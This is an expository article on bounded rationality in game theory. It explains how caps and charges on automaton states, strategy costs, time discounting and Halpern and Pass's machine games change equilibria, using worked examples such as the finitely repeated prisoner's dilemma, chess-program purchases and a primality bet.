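Neyman began with a different problem, a prisoner's dilemma in which both players know when the game will end. Suppose it lasts 100 rounds. Defecting is best in the last round because the opponent can't retaliate afterward. Since both players will defect in round 100 whatever happens, they have no reason to cooperate in round 99 either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, and players who follow it earn a total of 100 each instead of the 300 they would earn by cooperating throughout. Neyman notes that people in experiments do cooperate to some degree.

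A cap on the number of states can explain this, and the easiest case is a cap below the number of rounds. The lecture slides in the University of Illinois' *Rationality and Complexity* consider tit for tat when every machine must have at least two states and fewer than there are rounds. Two players who use it in the 100-round game earn 300 each. The only way to do better is to defect in round 100 and nowhere else, for a total of 301. But up to that point the opponent's moves are all the same, so the machine can find the last round only by counting, and this takes 100 states. A machine with 99 states could start to defect in round 99, but would then earn only 299. Tit for tat against itself is therefore an equilibrium for any cap from 2 to 99. (Halpern and Pass later got tit for tat in a game of fixed length from a charge for memory.)

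Neyman's three-page article, *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), goes further and allows machines that can easily count the rounds. Let T be the number of rounds, and let m₁ and m₂ be the caps on the two players' machines. For every positive whole number k there is a length T₀ such that, if T is at least T₀ and

T^(1/k) ≤ min(m₁, m₂) ≤ max(m₁, m₂) ≤ T^k,

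the game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies with average payoffs within 1/k of full cooperation. For k = 2 and 10,000 rounds, the caps can be anywhere from 100 to 100 million states, provided that 10,000 rounds is long enough for the theorem to apply. A larger k brings the players closer to full cooperation and allows a wider range of caps, but may require a longer game.

A machine with 100 million states has enough to count to 10,000 and defect at the end. The equilibrium prevents this by requiring the machine to store so much other information that it has no states left for counting. Rubinstein's book shows how this works in a simpler game. In each round, both players decide whether to continue or stop. They get 3 each for every round in which both continue. If only one stops, that player gets 5, the other gets 0, and the game ends. If both stop, they get 1 each. When there is no limit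 on the size of the machines, both players stop in the first round.

Now let the players send a message whenever they continue, and give each of them a machine with 1,000 states. In the first round, each player sends one of 998 possible messages, chosen at random. In every later round, each has to repeat the other's message, and a player who gets a wrong reply stops the game. The machine needs 998 states to remember the other's message, one to send the first message and one to stop, so it has none to spare. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and a player could gain an extra 2 by stopping in the last one. To do this for even one of the opponent's messages, the machine has to count rounds, which takes about a hundred states. The player then cannot reply correctly to about a hundred other messages, and so gains 2 in about one game in 1,000 but loses nearly 300 in about one game in ten.

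Neyman's players have no separate way to send messages, so they encode them in their moves. With two possible moves per round, a player can send any of 1,024 messages in ten rounds. The players spend the opening rounds sending and confirming messages, then cooperate for most of the game unless somebody makes a mistake, in which case they defect for the rest of it. Rubinstein finds this use of moves as a code artificial.

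Halpern and Pass object that many of these equilibria need large, intricate automata. The objection does not apply to tit for tat, which has two states and works under any cap too small for a machine to count the rounds. It is much stronger against the equilibria for larger caps, in which players fill their machines with messages whose only purpose is to use up memory. The theorem proves that bounded players could cooperate in this way, but it is hard to believe that people who cooperate in experiments do so.

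### How large the caps can be

*On Complexity as Bounded Rationality* (Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, 1994) extended Neyman's result to caps that grow faster than any fixed power of T. According to Neyman's survey, cooperation requires only that the smaller of the two caps grow without limit but *subexponentially*, which means that its logarithm becomes negligible compared with T as the game gets longer. The other player's machine can be as large as we like. In the limit, the equilibria then include every pair of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives each player at least 1, not just full cooperation. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis proved a special case of this result.

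If both players' caps grow exponentially with the number of rounds, they don't change the outcome. A machine with one state for every possible sequence of the opponent's earlier moves can carry out any strategy, and for T rounds this takes at most 2^T − 1 states. In a game of 10 rounds that is 1,023 states, so players capped at 1,023 still defect in every round. In a game of 100 rounds it is about 10^30, far more than any physical memory could hold. In long games, then, any realistic limit on memory is low enough to make cooperation possible.

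Exponential size also matters in games where one player's gain is the other's loss, which Ben-Porath (1993) studied in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*. In matching pennies, for example, one player wins if the two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. A player whose machine has the square or the cube of the opponent's number of states gains nothing from it in the long run, because the opponent can choose at random among long cycles of moves that the larger machine cannot track. With an exponentially larger machine, the player can identify the cycle and then win almost every round.

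The automata in these results can count only by using up states. Megiddo and Wigderson's *On Play by Means of Computing Machines* (1986) instead caps the internal states of Turing machines. A Turing machine can keep a running count on its tape, however long the game is, so it does not need a new state for each round. But its program must still contain the number T for it to stop at the right time. Limiting the states therefore limits the program's length more than the memory it can use, so "states" refers to quite different resources in the two models.

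### Charging for time

In *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, Fortnow and Santhanam (2009) penalize running time instead of memory, in games played only once. Each player chooses a Turing machine that can use random bits. If the machine takes t steps to produce its action, the player receives the game's payoff multiplied by (1 − δ)^t, where δ is a small number that can differ between players. Economists usually discount money that arrives late in the same way. A faster computer means a smaller δ, because each step takes less time. If a payoff loses half its value in a second, δ is roughly 10^−6 for a computer that runs a million steps a second and roughly 10^−12 for one that runs a trillion.

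Fortnow and Santhanam argue that a fixed time limit makes payoffs too sensitive to small differences in running time. Suppose Alice names a number and Bob has 100 seconds to factor it. If Bob needs 101 seconds, he loses his whole payoff. If the payoff instead shrinks by 1% a second, he keeps 36.6% of it after 100 seconds and 36.2% after 101.

This gives an answer to the factoring game that Ben-Sasson and colleagues posed. Fortnow and Santhanam assume that the two players' discount rates are polynomially related, so that neither player is overwhelmingly more patient than the other. Bob always wins if some program can factor numbers in polynomial time on average; otherwise, the game has equilibria in which Alice gets a large payoff. Fortnow and Santhanam also consider a game in which each player names a whole number and whoever names the larger one wins a pot of money. This game has no equilibrium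 in the standard theory, since a player can always name a larger number. With discounting, it has an equilibrium in which both players spend so long writing down their numbers that the prize is worth nothing by the time they finish.

Discounting also makes losses smaller, so a player who expects to lose money would want to compute for as long as possible. Fortnow and Santhanam avoid this by considering only games with positive payoffs, which excludes the primality bet and its $1,000 penalty.

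In *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines*, Chen and Tang cap either the running time or the storage space of Turing machines that play repeated games. They find that when time is limited, computing a best response to a strategy can be much harder than computing the strategy itself. *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* shows that without any limits, in many repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma, some strategies that a Turing machine can play have no best response that any Turing machine can play. Abreu and Rubinstein could rely on the fact that the best response to an automaton is never larger than the automaton itself, but no similar guarantee holds for more powerful machines.

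### Charging and capping compared

A cap works like a charge that is zero up to some limit and prohibitive beyond it. Two grim machines are therefore in equilibrium in the endless prisoner's dilemma under any cap of two states or more, because neither player gains by dropping the punishment state. A charge gives players a reason to delete states they are not using. This makes cooperation harder to sustain in the endless game, where they delete the states that punish, but easier in a game with a known end, where they do without the states that count rounds.

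The stopping game, without the messages, allows an exact comparison. A machine that never stops needs one state, and a machine that stops in the last round needs T. If each state costs c, the second machine earns 2 more and costs (T − 1)c more, so both players continue to the end in equilibrium if

c ≥ 2/(T − 1).

Under a cap of B states, the players continue to the end if B is less than T, the number of rounds. A charge of 0.02 per state and a cap of 100 states therefore both require a game of at least 101 rounds for this to happen.

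Raising the stakes changes the result under a charge but not under a cap. If we double all the payoffs, stopping in the last round gains 4 instead of 2, and a charge of 0.02 then supports continuing only in games of at least 201 rounds. Under the cap, the minimum is still 101. Fortnow and Santhanam's discount takes a share of each payoff, so doubling every payoff does not change how long a player should compute either. People presumably think harder when more is at stake, and of the three rules only the subtracted charge reflects this. A cap is more natural for an agent with fixed memory. Some theorists have also used capped automata to study one-person decisions.

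Rubinstein doubts that either approach explains why people cooperate in games with a known end. Even if the game were short and the players had all the time and talent needed to analyse it, Rubinstein would not expect them to stop in the first round. The argument that they should is a proof by induction, a standard tool in mathematics but not part of ordinary human reasoning. If that is right, the difficulty of counting to 100 does little to explain their behaviour, and an accurate model would have to describe how people do reason about such games. Rubinstein thinks epsilon-equilibrium does no better. Players who ignore gains of up to 2 will continue to the end of a game of any length, even one of a single round, which is the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

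## Ben-Sasson, Kalai and Kalai: a fixed cost for each strategy

Charging for states requires the players to be automata. In 2006, Ben-Sasson and colleagues proposed a charge that works in any game with a finite number of strategies. Each strategy has a fixed cost, which is subtracted from the player's payoff whatever the others do. The cost can depend on the number of states in an automaton, or represent anything else measured in the same units as the payoffs.

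Ben-Sasson and colleagues open with the factoring game, in which Player 1 chooses an n-bit number and Player 2 wins 1 from Player 1 by factoring it or loses 1 by failing. They treat each of Player 2's strategies as a circuit, a fixed network of logic gates that takes in the number and outputs its factors. Circuits with more gates cost more. A circuit that succeeds with probability q and costs c yields 2q − 1 − c on average, while giving up yields −1, so the circuit is worth using only if c is less than 2q. If no circuit meets this condition, Player 2 gives up and Player 1 wins.

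The success rate q depends on how Player 1 chooses the number. If Player 1 always named the same number, Player 2 could use a tiny circuit that printed its stored factors, so Player 1 has to choose at random. Suppose Player 1 picks one of M equally likely numbers, and Player 2 considers a circuit that looks up the answer in a table, at a cost of 0.001 per entry. A table with k entries raises Player 2's average winnings by 2k/M and costs 0.001k, so no table is worth building if M is more than 2,000. Whether a circuit that actually factors numbers is worth its cost depends on how hard factoring is. Ben-Sasson and colleagues left that question open, and Fortnow and Santhanam later answered it only for their own model.

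### The definition

Let s be the list of all the players' strategies, sᵢ the strategy of player i, and pᵢ(s) that player's payoff before costs. With strategy costs, player i receives

pᵢ(s) − cᵢ(sᵢ).

The cost cᵢ depends only on the player's own strategy. The cost of a mixed strategy is the average cost of the strategies in the mixture, weighted by their probabilities, so randomising adds no cost. The game with costs is therefore also a finite game, and Nash's theorem guarantees that it has an equilibrium.

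Charging players for one action can change how often they play the others without changing how often they play that one. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors a win pays 1, a loss costs 1, and both players must also pay 0.3 whenever they play rock. In equilibrium, they still play rock a third of the time, but they play paper only 23% of the time and scissors 43%. Players are willing to mix only if all three actions do equally well, so rock has to win more often to make up for its charge. This requires the opponent to play more scissors and less paper. Each player pays 0.1 in charges on average and has an expected payoff of −0.1.

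### Choosing a chess program

Ben-Sasson and colleagues work through an example in which two people prepare for a game of computer chess with a $100,000 prize. Each must choose either program A for $10,000 or the stronger program B for $50,000, without knowing the other's choice. The table gives White's chance of winning, ignoring draws, followed by the average net earnings of White and Black in thousands of dollars.

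| | Black buys A | Black buys B |
|---|---|---|
| White buys A | 55%: 45, 35 | 13%: 3, 37 |
| White buys B | 93%: 43, −3 | 51%: 1, −1 |

White is more likely to win when both players use the same program, but Black gains more from the stronger program, B, which costs $40,000 more than A. B raises White's chance of winning by 38 percentage points, from 55% to 93% if Black has A and from 13% to 51% if Black has B. That increase is worth $38,000, so White should buy A whatever Black does. B raises Black's chance by 42 points, from 45% to 87% if White has A and from 7% to 49% if White has B. That is worth $42,000, so Black should buy B whatever White does. In the only equilibrium, White buys A and Black buys B. Black then wins 87% of games and, after paying for the programs, earns $34,000 more than White on average.

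This reversal happens only in a narrow range of prices. If B's extra cost over A were below $38,000, both players would buy B and White would win 51% of games. If it were above $42,000, both would buy A and White would win 55%. At the original prices, Black alone buys B only if the prize is between about $95,000 and $105,000. The example shows that a small difference in what a strategy is worth to each player can decide who wins, but it gives no reason to expect that costs will usually favour the weaker side.

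### Paying the costs to the opponent

Before costs, the chess game is *constant-sum*, meaning that the two players' payoffs always add up to the same total k, here 100. Every two-person game of this kind has a *value* v such that Player 1 has a strategy that guarantees at least v on average and Player 2 has one that guarantees at least k − v. These strategies are called *optimal*, and a pair of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when both are optimal.

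Strategy costs seem to spoil this, because the total left for the players now depends on what they spend. Ben-Sasson and colleagues get round the problem by imagining that each player pays the cost to the opponent instead of to a third party. In this transfer game, the payoffs are

q₁(s₁, s₂) = p₁(s₁, s₂) − c₁(s₁) + c₂(s₂)

q₂(s₁, s₂) = p₂(s₁, s₂) − c₂(s₂) + c₁(s₁).

The costs cancel when we add the two lines, so the transfer game is constant-sum with the same total k. When Player 1 switches strategies, the payment from Player 2 stays the same, because it depends only on what Player 2 does. Player 1 therefore gains or loses exactly as much as in the original game with costs. The same is true of Player 2, so the two games have the same best responses and the same equilibria.

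In the chess example, the transfer game looks like this, with White's payoff first:

| | Black buys A | Black buys B |
|---|---|---|
| White buys A | 55, 45 | 53, 47 |
| White buys B | 53, 47 | 51, 49 |

White always does better by 2 with A, and Black always does better by 2 with B, so the value is 53. To get back to the real game, we subtract the payment each player received from the other. Subtracting Black's 50 leaves White with 3, and subtracting White's 10 leaves Black with 37, as in the original table.

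The general theorem follows in the same way. A strategy that guarantees Player 1 at least v in the transfer game guarantees at least v minus Player 2's cost in the real game. Likewise, Player 2 can guarantee k − v minus Player 1's cost. These two amounts add up to k minus both costs, which is all the money there is, so in equilibrium each player gets exactly the guaranteed amount. A player's guarantee depends on what the opponent spends because the opponent buys a stronger program to take winnings from that player. For example, White's program A guarantees 43 if Black buys A but only 3 if Black buys the stronger program, B.

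The transfer game also explains what happened to White's advantage. In any constant-sum game, a player who would do at least as well as the opponent if they swapped strategies gets at least half the total in equilibrium. White meets this condition, since playing A against B wins 13% of games for White and only 7% for Black. In the transfer game, White gets 53 and Black gets 47. But most of White's 53 is Black's payment for program B, which goes to the program's seller in the real game.

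The same device works with more than two players if each player pays their cost to the others in equal shares. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2016), in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*, apply it to contests in which each player's chance of winning a prize is their share of the total spending. With a prize of 100 and two identical players, each spends 25 in equilibrium and earns 25 on average. With ten players, each spends 9 and earns 1, so together they spend 90% of the prize. The transfer game is still constant-sum, but constant-sum games with three or more players generally lack a value that each player can guarantee, so the rest of the theorem does not extend to them.

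### Choosing among optimal strategies

Some games have several equilibria, and players who aim for different ones can end up with neither. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right, but not if one keeps left and the other keeps right. In a two-person constant-sum game, any optimal strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any optimal strategy of the other, so the equilibria are interchangeable and the players don't have to coordinate. The same is true of the game with costs, because it has the same equilibria as its transfer game, which is constant-sum.

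Costs do introduce one new feature. In an ordinary constant-sum game, every equilibrium gives the players the same payoffs, whereas with costs the payoffs can differ. Ben-Sasson and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which each player has four strategies, A to D, costing 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the payoffs before costs add up to 10. Player 1's optimal strategies are A, B and any mixture of them, and Player 2's are C, D and any mixture. The net payoffs are:

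| | Player 2 uses C | Player 2 uses D |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 uses A | 2, 4 | 1, 4 |
| Player 1 uses B | 2, 3 | 1, 3 |

Program B costs Player 1 1 more than A but also wins 1 more from Player 2, so Player 1 gets the same from either program, while Player 2 gets 1 less when Player 1 uses B. In general, Player 1's net payoff in equilibrium is v − c₂, which depends on Player 2's cost but not on Player 1's own. A player who chooses a more expensive optimal strategy therefore only hurts the opponent. The possible equilibrium payoffs, plotted with one player on each axis, fill a rectangle, here from (1, 3) to (2, 4). Ben-Sasson and colleagues suggest that A and C are the most natural choice, since they leave both players with the most money. But neither player has a selfish reason to choose the cheaper strategy.

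Such ties are probably rare. Hwang and Rey-Bellet show that a finite two-player game of this kind has either one equilibrium or infinitely many, and typically has one. For example, if B's cost to Player 1 were 2.1 instead of 2, A would be Player 1's only optimal strategy.

The theorem also makes equilibria easy to compute, because linear programming can solve the transfer game in a number of steps that grows only as a power of the number of strategies. Computer scientists know of no comparably fast method for two-player games in general.

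### Learning to play

Players may also reach an equilibrium by trial and error. The simplest rule is to choose the best reply to the opponent's last move, but players who follow it can repeat the same cycle of moves. In rock-paper-scissors with a charge of 0.3 for rock, two players who start with rock will both play paper next, then scissors, then rock again. They play each action a third of the time, whereas in equilibrium they would play paper only 23% of the time.

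In *fictitious play*, which George Brown introduced in 1951, each player instead chooses the best response to the opponent's average behaviour so far. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that in two-person zero-sum games the players' average behaviour approaches the set of equilibria. This still holds when strategies have costs. Fictitious play uses only best responses, so players make the same moves in the game with costs as in the transfer game, where Robinson's theorem applies.

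Fictitious play requires players to know the payoffs and see each other's moves. *No-regret* methods can do without both. A player's regret after T rounds is how much more they would have earned per round, on average, with the best single strategy, if the opponent had made the same moves:

(1/T) × max over s of Σₜ [payoff of s in round t − payoff actually received in round t].

A no-regret method ensures that this amount falls to zero or below in the long run. Some only require the player to try different strategies and record the results. Computer scientists call these bandit algorithms, after the gambler who has to find out which slot machine pays best.

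Regret is the same in the transfer game as in the real game with costs, because the payment from the opponent appears in both terms and cancels. According to *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (2026), Freund and Schapire proved in 1999 that in a zero-sum game the players' average strategies form an epsilon-equilibrium, with epsilon equal to the sum of their regrets. If two players of the chess game each have a regret of $500, neither could gain more than $1,000 by departing from their average strategy. The players only need to keep track of their own earnings after costs, and don't have to work out the transfer game or know what their opponent's strategies cost.

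Learning can still be slow. In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) construct zero-sum games in which fictitious play converges arbitrarily slowly. In one with 76 actions per player, halving the distance from equilibrium takes roughly 256 times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin had conjectured in 1959 that about four times as many would always be enough, which is what standard no-regret methods guarantee. These zero-sum games are also games with strategy costs, in which every cost is zero, so fictitious play can be just as slow in games with strategy costs.

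Fictitious play may also approach the set of equilibria without settling on any one of them. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) gives conditions under which this is unavoidable. In one of its games, Player 1 can use the first of two actions anywhere from a quarter to three quarters of the time in equilibrium, and fictitious play never settles on a proportion. This doesn't affect the payoffs in a zero-sum game. But suppose Moon's game is the transfer game of a game with strategy costs, in which Player 1's first action costs 1 more than the second. Player 1's average cost then keeps changing, and Player 2's average payoff changes with it, by up to 0.5 in the long run. So with strategy costs, fictitious play still converges to the set of equilibria, but the players' average payoffs are no longer guaranteed to converge.

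### Commuters who dislike turns

The second class of games that Ben-Sasson and colleagues study is *potential games*. Each has a function Φ, the potential, that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes strategy. Every change that benefits the player making it therefore raises Φ. A finite game has finitely many combinations of strategies, so these changes must eventually stop. At that point nobody can gain by changing alone, and the players have reached an equilibrium without randomising.

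These games keep their potential when strategies have costs. The new potential is

Φ(s) − c₁(s₁) − … − c_N(s_N).

When one player changes strategy, only that player's cost changes, so the new potential and the player's net payoff change by the same amount.

The example is a road network in which travel times increase with traffic. Most commuters would not take a very complicated route to save a few minutes, so Ben-Sasson and colleagues add a cost of λ times the square of the number of turns, where λ measures how much commuters dislike turning. Suppose ten people drive to the same office. The main road has no turns, and its travel time is 4 minutes multiplied by the number of cars on it. The back streets have three turns and always take 18 minutes. If λ is zero, four people take the main road and arrive in 16 minutes. A fifth driver would raise that to 20 minutes, so the other six take the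 back streets.

With λ equal to 1 minute, three turns are as bad as 9 extra minutes, so taking the back streets is as bad as a 27-minute drive with no turns. If all ten start on the main road, they face a 40-minute drive, and people switch one at a time until six are left. Those six drive for 24 minutes, although the back streets would take only 18. They are choosing their best route given how much they dislike turns, though an observer who looked only at travel times might think they were making a mistake.

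The results for constant-sum games and potential games have a common explanation. Strategy costs alone form a game in which each player's payoff depends only on that player's own choice. Hwang and Rey-Bellet show that such a game has the same incentives as some zero-sum game and also as some game in which all players share one payoff. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play*, prove that adding such a game to a two-player game of either kind gives another game of the same kind, so fictitious play still converges. Their result also covers contests with unequal stakes, such as a chess match in which winning is worth twice as much to Black as to White.

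Lloyd Shapley showed in the 1960s that fictitious play can fail in games outside these classes, even without costs. It can also be impractical in potential games. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games* (Panageas, Patris and colleagues, 2023) constructs two-player games with identical payoffs in which the number of rounds needed to reach equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of strategies. Players who have to limit their computation could hardly learn this way, and the model does not charge them for learning.

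### Where fixed costs stop working

The proof requires that each player's cost not depend on what the opponent does. Ben-Sasson and colleagues give the example of chess players who rent their computers and pay for the time they use. Each player's bill then depends on how long the game lasts, which depends partly on the opponent's program. In the transfer game, Black would receive White's rental fees and might choose a slow, defensive program to increase them. In the real game, the fees go to the rental company, so Black doesn't have this reason to play slowly. The two games therefore no longer have the same best responses, and the proof fails.

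A fixed cost also cannot vary with the input. Running time can still be averaged over the inputs to give a fixed cost if no player controls them, as with a shuffled deck of cards. In the factoring game, however, Player 2's input is Player 1's move, so the average depends on which numbers Player 1 tends to name. The game fits the model if Player 2's cost is based on the number of gates in a circuit, which is the same for every input, but not if it is based on running time. *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (Halpern and Pass, 2008) allows costs to vary with the input. It also allows a player's payoff to depend on how much computing the others do, as when two players race to solve a problem.

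The model also takes the list of available strategies as given, and the chess example shows that changing the list can change the outcome. Suppose a third program becomes available for $30,000 and raises either player's chance of winning by 25 percentage points compared with A. It costs $20,000 more than A, so either player gains a net $5,000 by buying it instead of A. Black gains only $2,000 by buying B instead of A, and White loses $2,000. Both players therefore buy the new program, and White wins 55% of games again.

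In principle, one could list every possible chess strategy with its computing cost, but Ben-Sasson and colleagues say they could not analyse so large a game. They argue that in practice people choose from a short list, and that writing a new program is just one more strategy with its own cost. They also assume that both players agree on how well each program does against the others, and suggest that learning could sometimes replace this knowledge. Learning is a reasonable substitute when the programs already exist and can play many test games. It is less convincing for a program that nobody has written, since its cost and strength may be unknown until someone develops it.

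## Halpern and Pass: games played by Turing machines

In Halpern and Pass's *Bayesian machine games*, a program no longer carries a fixed penalty. Each player chooses a Turing machine, and payoffs depend on both what the machines do and how much computation they use. The first draft of the paper dates from April 2007, and the final version appeared in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2015.

### The parts of a machine game

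In an ordinary *Bayesian game*, chance, which game theorists call nature, first gives each player a type, and everyone knows how likely each combination of types is. Each player then takes one action. A Bayesian machine game adds machines and complexities to this. Its parts are:

- the players, numbered 1 to m;
- a set of Turing machines to choose from;
- the possible combinations of types, with one type for each player and one for nature;
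- a probability for each combination;
- a complexity function Cᵢ for each player, which assigns a whole number to a machine together with what it reads;
- a utility function uᵢ for each player, which gives the player's payoff for any combination of types, actions and complexities.

The primality bet is a machine game with one player. The type is the number, and the action is the answer the machine prints. All types and actions are strings of 0s and 1s. If a machine never stops, its output counts as a special symbol, so the utility function can assign a payoff to that case.

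Nature's type represents facts that affect the payoffs but that no machine receives as input. An ordinary game does not need it, because one can replace the payoffs with their averages over these facts. When payoffs also depend on the complexity of a machine's computation, including nature's type makes the model more general, because that complexity may depend on it. For example, someone who rents a computer may not know how fast it will be. Halpern and Pass leave this dependence out of their main definition for simplicity, but say that adding it is straightforward.

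The complexity function might count a machine's steps, for instance, but only the utility function determines how those steps affect the player's utility. One player might lose a cent per step, another might lose nothing until a deadline and everything after it, and a third might care only about being faster than a rival. In the 2008 version, Halpern and Pass reserve complexity 0 for a machine that does nothing, not even read its input. Other machines can still run without a penalty if the utility function ignores small complexities.

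### What a machine reads

A machine that uses randomness has a second input, an endless series of fair coin tosses. The machine's *view* is the part of the type it reads, together with the random bits it uses. Suppose a player's type is a report 1,000 bits long, and the machine reads the first ten bits, tosses two coins and stops. Its view is those twelve bits. Any other report that begins with the same ten bits gives the same view if the coins fall the same way, so the machine's output and complexity are also the same.

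Ordinary game theory can treat the whole report as the player's information because reading it doesn't lower the player's utility. When reading does lower utility, a player may prefer to leave most of the report unread rather than read it all and ignore most of it.

Complexity depends on the view as well as the machine because a machine that uses trial division, for example, can do very different amounts of work on different inputs. A machine's running time can also vary with its coin tosses, even when the input is the same. A common kind of randomised primality test picks numbers at random and uses each one to look for proof that the input is composite. It may find proof at the first attempt or only at the third.

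### Payoffs and equilibrium

If the players choose machines M₁ to Mₘ, the expected utility of player i is

Uᵢ(M₁, …, Mₘ) = E[uᵢ(t, a₁, …, aₘ, c₁, …, cₘ)].

Here t is the combination of types, including nature's. Player j's action aⱼ is the output Mⱼ(tⱼ; rⱼ) of that player's machine, given type tⱼ and random bits rⱼ, and cⱼ is the machine's complexity Cⱼ(Mⱼ, tⱼ; rⱼ). E is the average over all types and random bits.

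The machines form an epsilon-equilibrium if, for every player i and every other machine M′ᵢ that the player could choose,

Uᵢ(Mᵢ, M₋ᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(M′ᵢ, M₋ᵢ) − ε,

where M₋ᵢ stands for the other players' machines. A Nash equilibrium is the case where ε is 0. This is the usual definition, with machines in place of strategies. However, the coin tosses now take place inside the machine, so the complexity function can charge for them. That is why some machine games have no equilibrium, including a version of rock-paper-scissors.

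Each player's payoff can depend on everyone's complexity because it sometimes matters who finishes first. Halpern and Pass (2019), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games*, mention the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, where contestants can think for longer before pressing the buzzer or answer sooner and make more mistakes. Suppose two contestants each choose between a quick program that is right 80% of the time and a careful one that is right 95% of the time. Whoever finishes first has to answer, and wins 1 if right or loses 1 if wrong, while the other gets nothing. A coin toss breaks ties. The average payoffs are:

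| | Second is quick | Second is careful |
|---|---|---|
| First is quick | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.60, 0 |
| First is careful | 0, 0.60 | 0.45, 0.45 |

The quick program does better against both quick and careful opponents, so both contestants use it and get 0.30 each, although each would get 0.45 if both were careful. Neither is charged for computing time, and each hurries only because the other might answer first.

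Fortnow and Santhanam argue that players should normally be penalized only for their own computation, because a player who finishes early can do something else while waiting for the other. This is a good argument against penalizing players for waiting, but it doesn't apply to a quiz in which the faster player gets to answer. Halpern and Pass's results also hold if each player's payoff depends on the complexity of only that player's machine, so their theory doesn't require payoffs to depend on the complexity of other players' machines.

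### Earlier models as special cases

Halpern and Pass's model reduces to Ben-Sasson and colleagues' model when each program has a fixed complexity, whatever its view, that is subtracted from the payoff. In the chess example, program A has complexity 10 and program B has complexity 50, in thousands of dollars. A machine that tosses a fair coin to choose between them has the complexity of whichever program it picks, so its average cost is 30, the same as for a mixed strategy in the original model.

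For Rubinstein's model, the machines are finite automata and complexity is the number of states. Because the automata respond to each other during play, the basic model must be extended to let machines exchange messages. *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* (2026) presents a recent model of this kind, in which each state has a positive cost and two grim machines are again not in equilibrium.

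Rubinstein's preferences are harder to fit into Halpern and Pass's framework. His players care about states only to break ties, and any fixed penalty per state, however small, would sometimes outweigh a gain in average payoff. But two finite automata always end up repeating a cycle, so the possible average payoffs can be arranged in a list, and so can their combinations with numbers of states. The items on such a list can always be numbered so that better outcomes get higher numbers. These numbers only rank the outcomes, so averaging them over coin tosses would be meaningless, but no averaging is needed here because each of Rubinstein's players chooses a single automaton without randomising.

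The framework also covers caps. To cap the number of states, one removes the larger machines from the set of available machines and charges nothing for the rest. Fortnow and Santhanam's discount for time is another choice of utility function. Because the framework allows so many kinds of cost, it rules out very little behaviour by itself. Halpern and Pass acknowledge this, and add that predictions come from particular assumptions about costs, such as a charge for memory or for randomising.

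### The best plan may not be best for each number

In an ordinary Bayesian game, an equilibrium strategy is also the best choice for each type the player can have. If another action were better for one type, the player could switch to it for that type alone and raise their average payoff. Halpern and Pass use the primality bet with numbers of about a hundred bits to show that an equilibrium strategy in a machine game need not be best for each type.

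The player's number is equally likely to be any of the 2^99 odd numbers between 2^100 and 2^101. As before, a right answer pays 2, a wrong one costs 1,000 and passing pays 1. Printing a fixed answer takes one unit of time. Machines that take less than two units are free, and all others cost 2. Testing whether a number is prime takes more than two units for every number in the range. About 2.9% of the numbers are prime, so the main options have these average payoffs:

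| Machine | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Always passes | 1 |
| Tests the number and answers correctly | 0 |
| Always says "composite" | about −27 |
| Always says "prime" | about −971 |

The player should therefore choose the machine that always passes. But suppose the number is a particular prime, N. The best machine for N prints "prime" immediately and earns 2. In an ordinary game, the player could say "prime" for N and pass on every other number. Here, a machine that did this would have to read the number to check whether it was N. This takes more than two units of time, so the machine would earn 0 on N, less than it would get by passing.

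Halpern and Pass point out that the example relies on a strong assumption. To know that "prime" is the best answer for N, the player must already know that N is prime, perhaps from long experience of the game. We can drop this assumption by letting nature's type determine whether N counts as prime, and giving the player a probability q that it does. Saying "prime" is then better than passing only if q is above 1001/1002 (about 99.9%), and saying "composite" is better only if q is below 1/1002 (about 0.1%). A player who knows only the size of N will put q at about 2.9% and pass, which is also the best plan beforehand. So the plan and the best choice for N differ in this example only because the player is assumed to know, without computing it, whether N is prime.

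The example also depends on the player choosing one machine for all the numbers. In a short 2011 summary of their work, Halpern and Pass instead define a strategy as a rule that picks a machine for each type. Under that definition, the player could pick the "prime" machine for every prime and the "composite" machine for every composite number, and would earn 2 every time without any computation. The rule would tell the numbers apart, and the complexity of doing so would not count against the player. In the full version, the machine has to tell them apart.

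### Changing machines midway

A player might also want to change machines after the computation has started. In their 2019 paper, Halpern and Pass treat each step of the computation as a move in a longer game, in which the player knows only what the machine's current state represents. The machine that always passes never reads the number, so its player learns nothing that would be a reason to change.

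Whether players stick to their plans can depend on whether they are charged for a machine's number of states or its running time. Suppose the input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a simple rule of thumb earns 5 on either. Adding a special routine for 0 would raise the payoff on that input to 8, before a complexity charge of 2. (The numbers are made up, but the case resembles one in the 2019 paper.) If the charge is for extra states, it applies on both inputs. The larger machine then earns 6 on input 0 and 3 on input 1, or 4.5 on average, so the player should leave the routine out. But a player who has just read a 0 would rather have the routine, because 6 is more than 5. If the charge is for running time, it applies only when the routine runs. The larger machine then averages 5.5, so the player should include the routine from the start and has no reason to change later.

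Halpern and Pass call a complexity function *local* if changing what a machine does after it reaches some state does not affect the complexity of runs that never reach that state. Running time and the amount of memory used in a run are local, but the number of states is not. In a *sequential equilibrium*, each machine must be the best choice at every state it could reach, as well as at the start. Halpern and Pass define one version for players who plan everything beforehand and another for players who can reconsider midway, and prove that the two coincide when complexity is local. They also suggest thinking of states as hardware, which a player can't replace mid-computation. If players can only change to machines with the same number of states, counting states does not make the two versions differ either.

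### Strict equilibria that use randomness

An equilibrium is *strict* if every player would do worse by changing to any other strategy. In an ordinary game, no equilibrium in which a player randomises is strict. Players mix rock, paper and scissors only when all three do equally well, so they would lose nothing by always choosing rock. Critics of mixed equilibria often object that players therefore have no positive reason to randomise in the right proportions.

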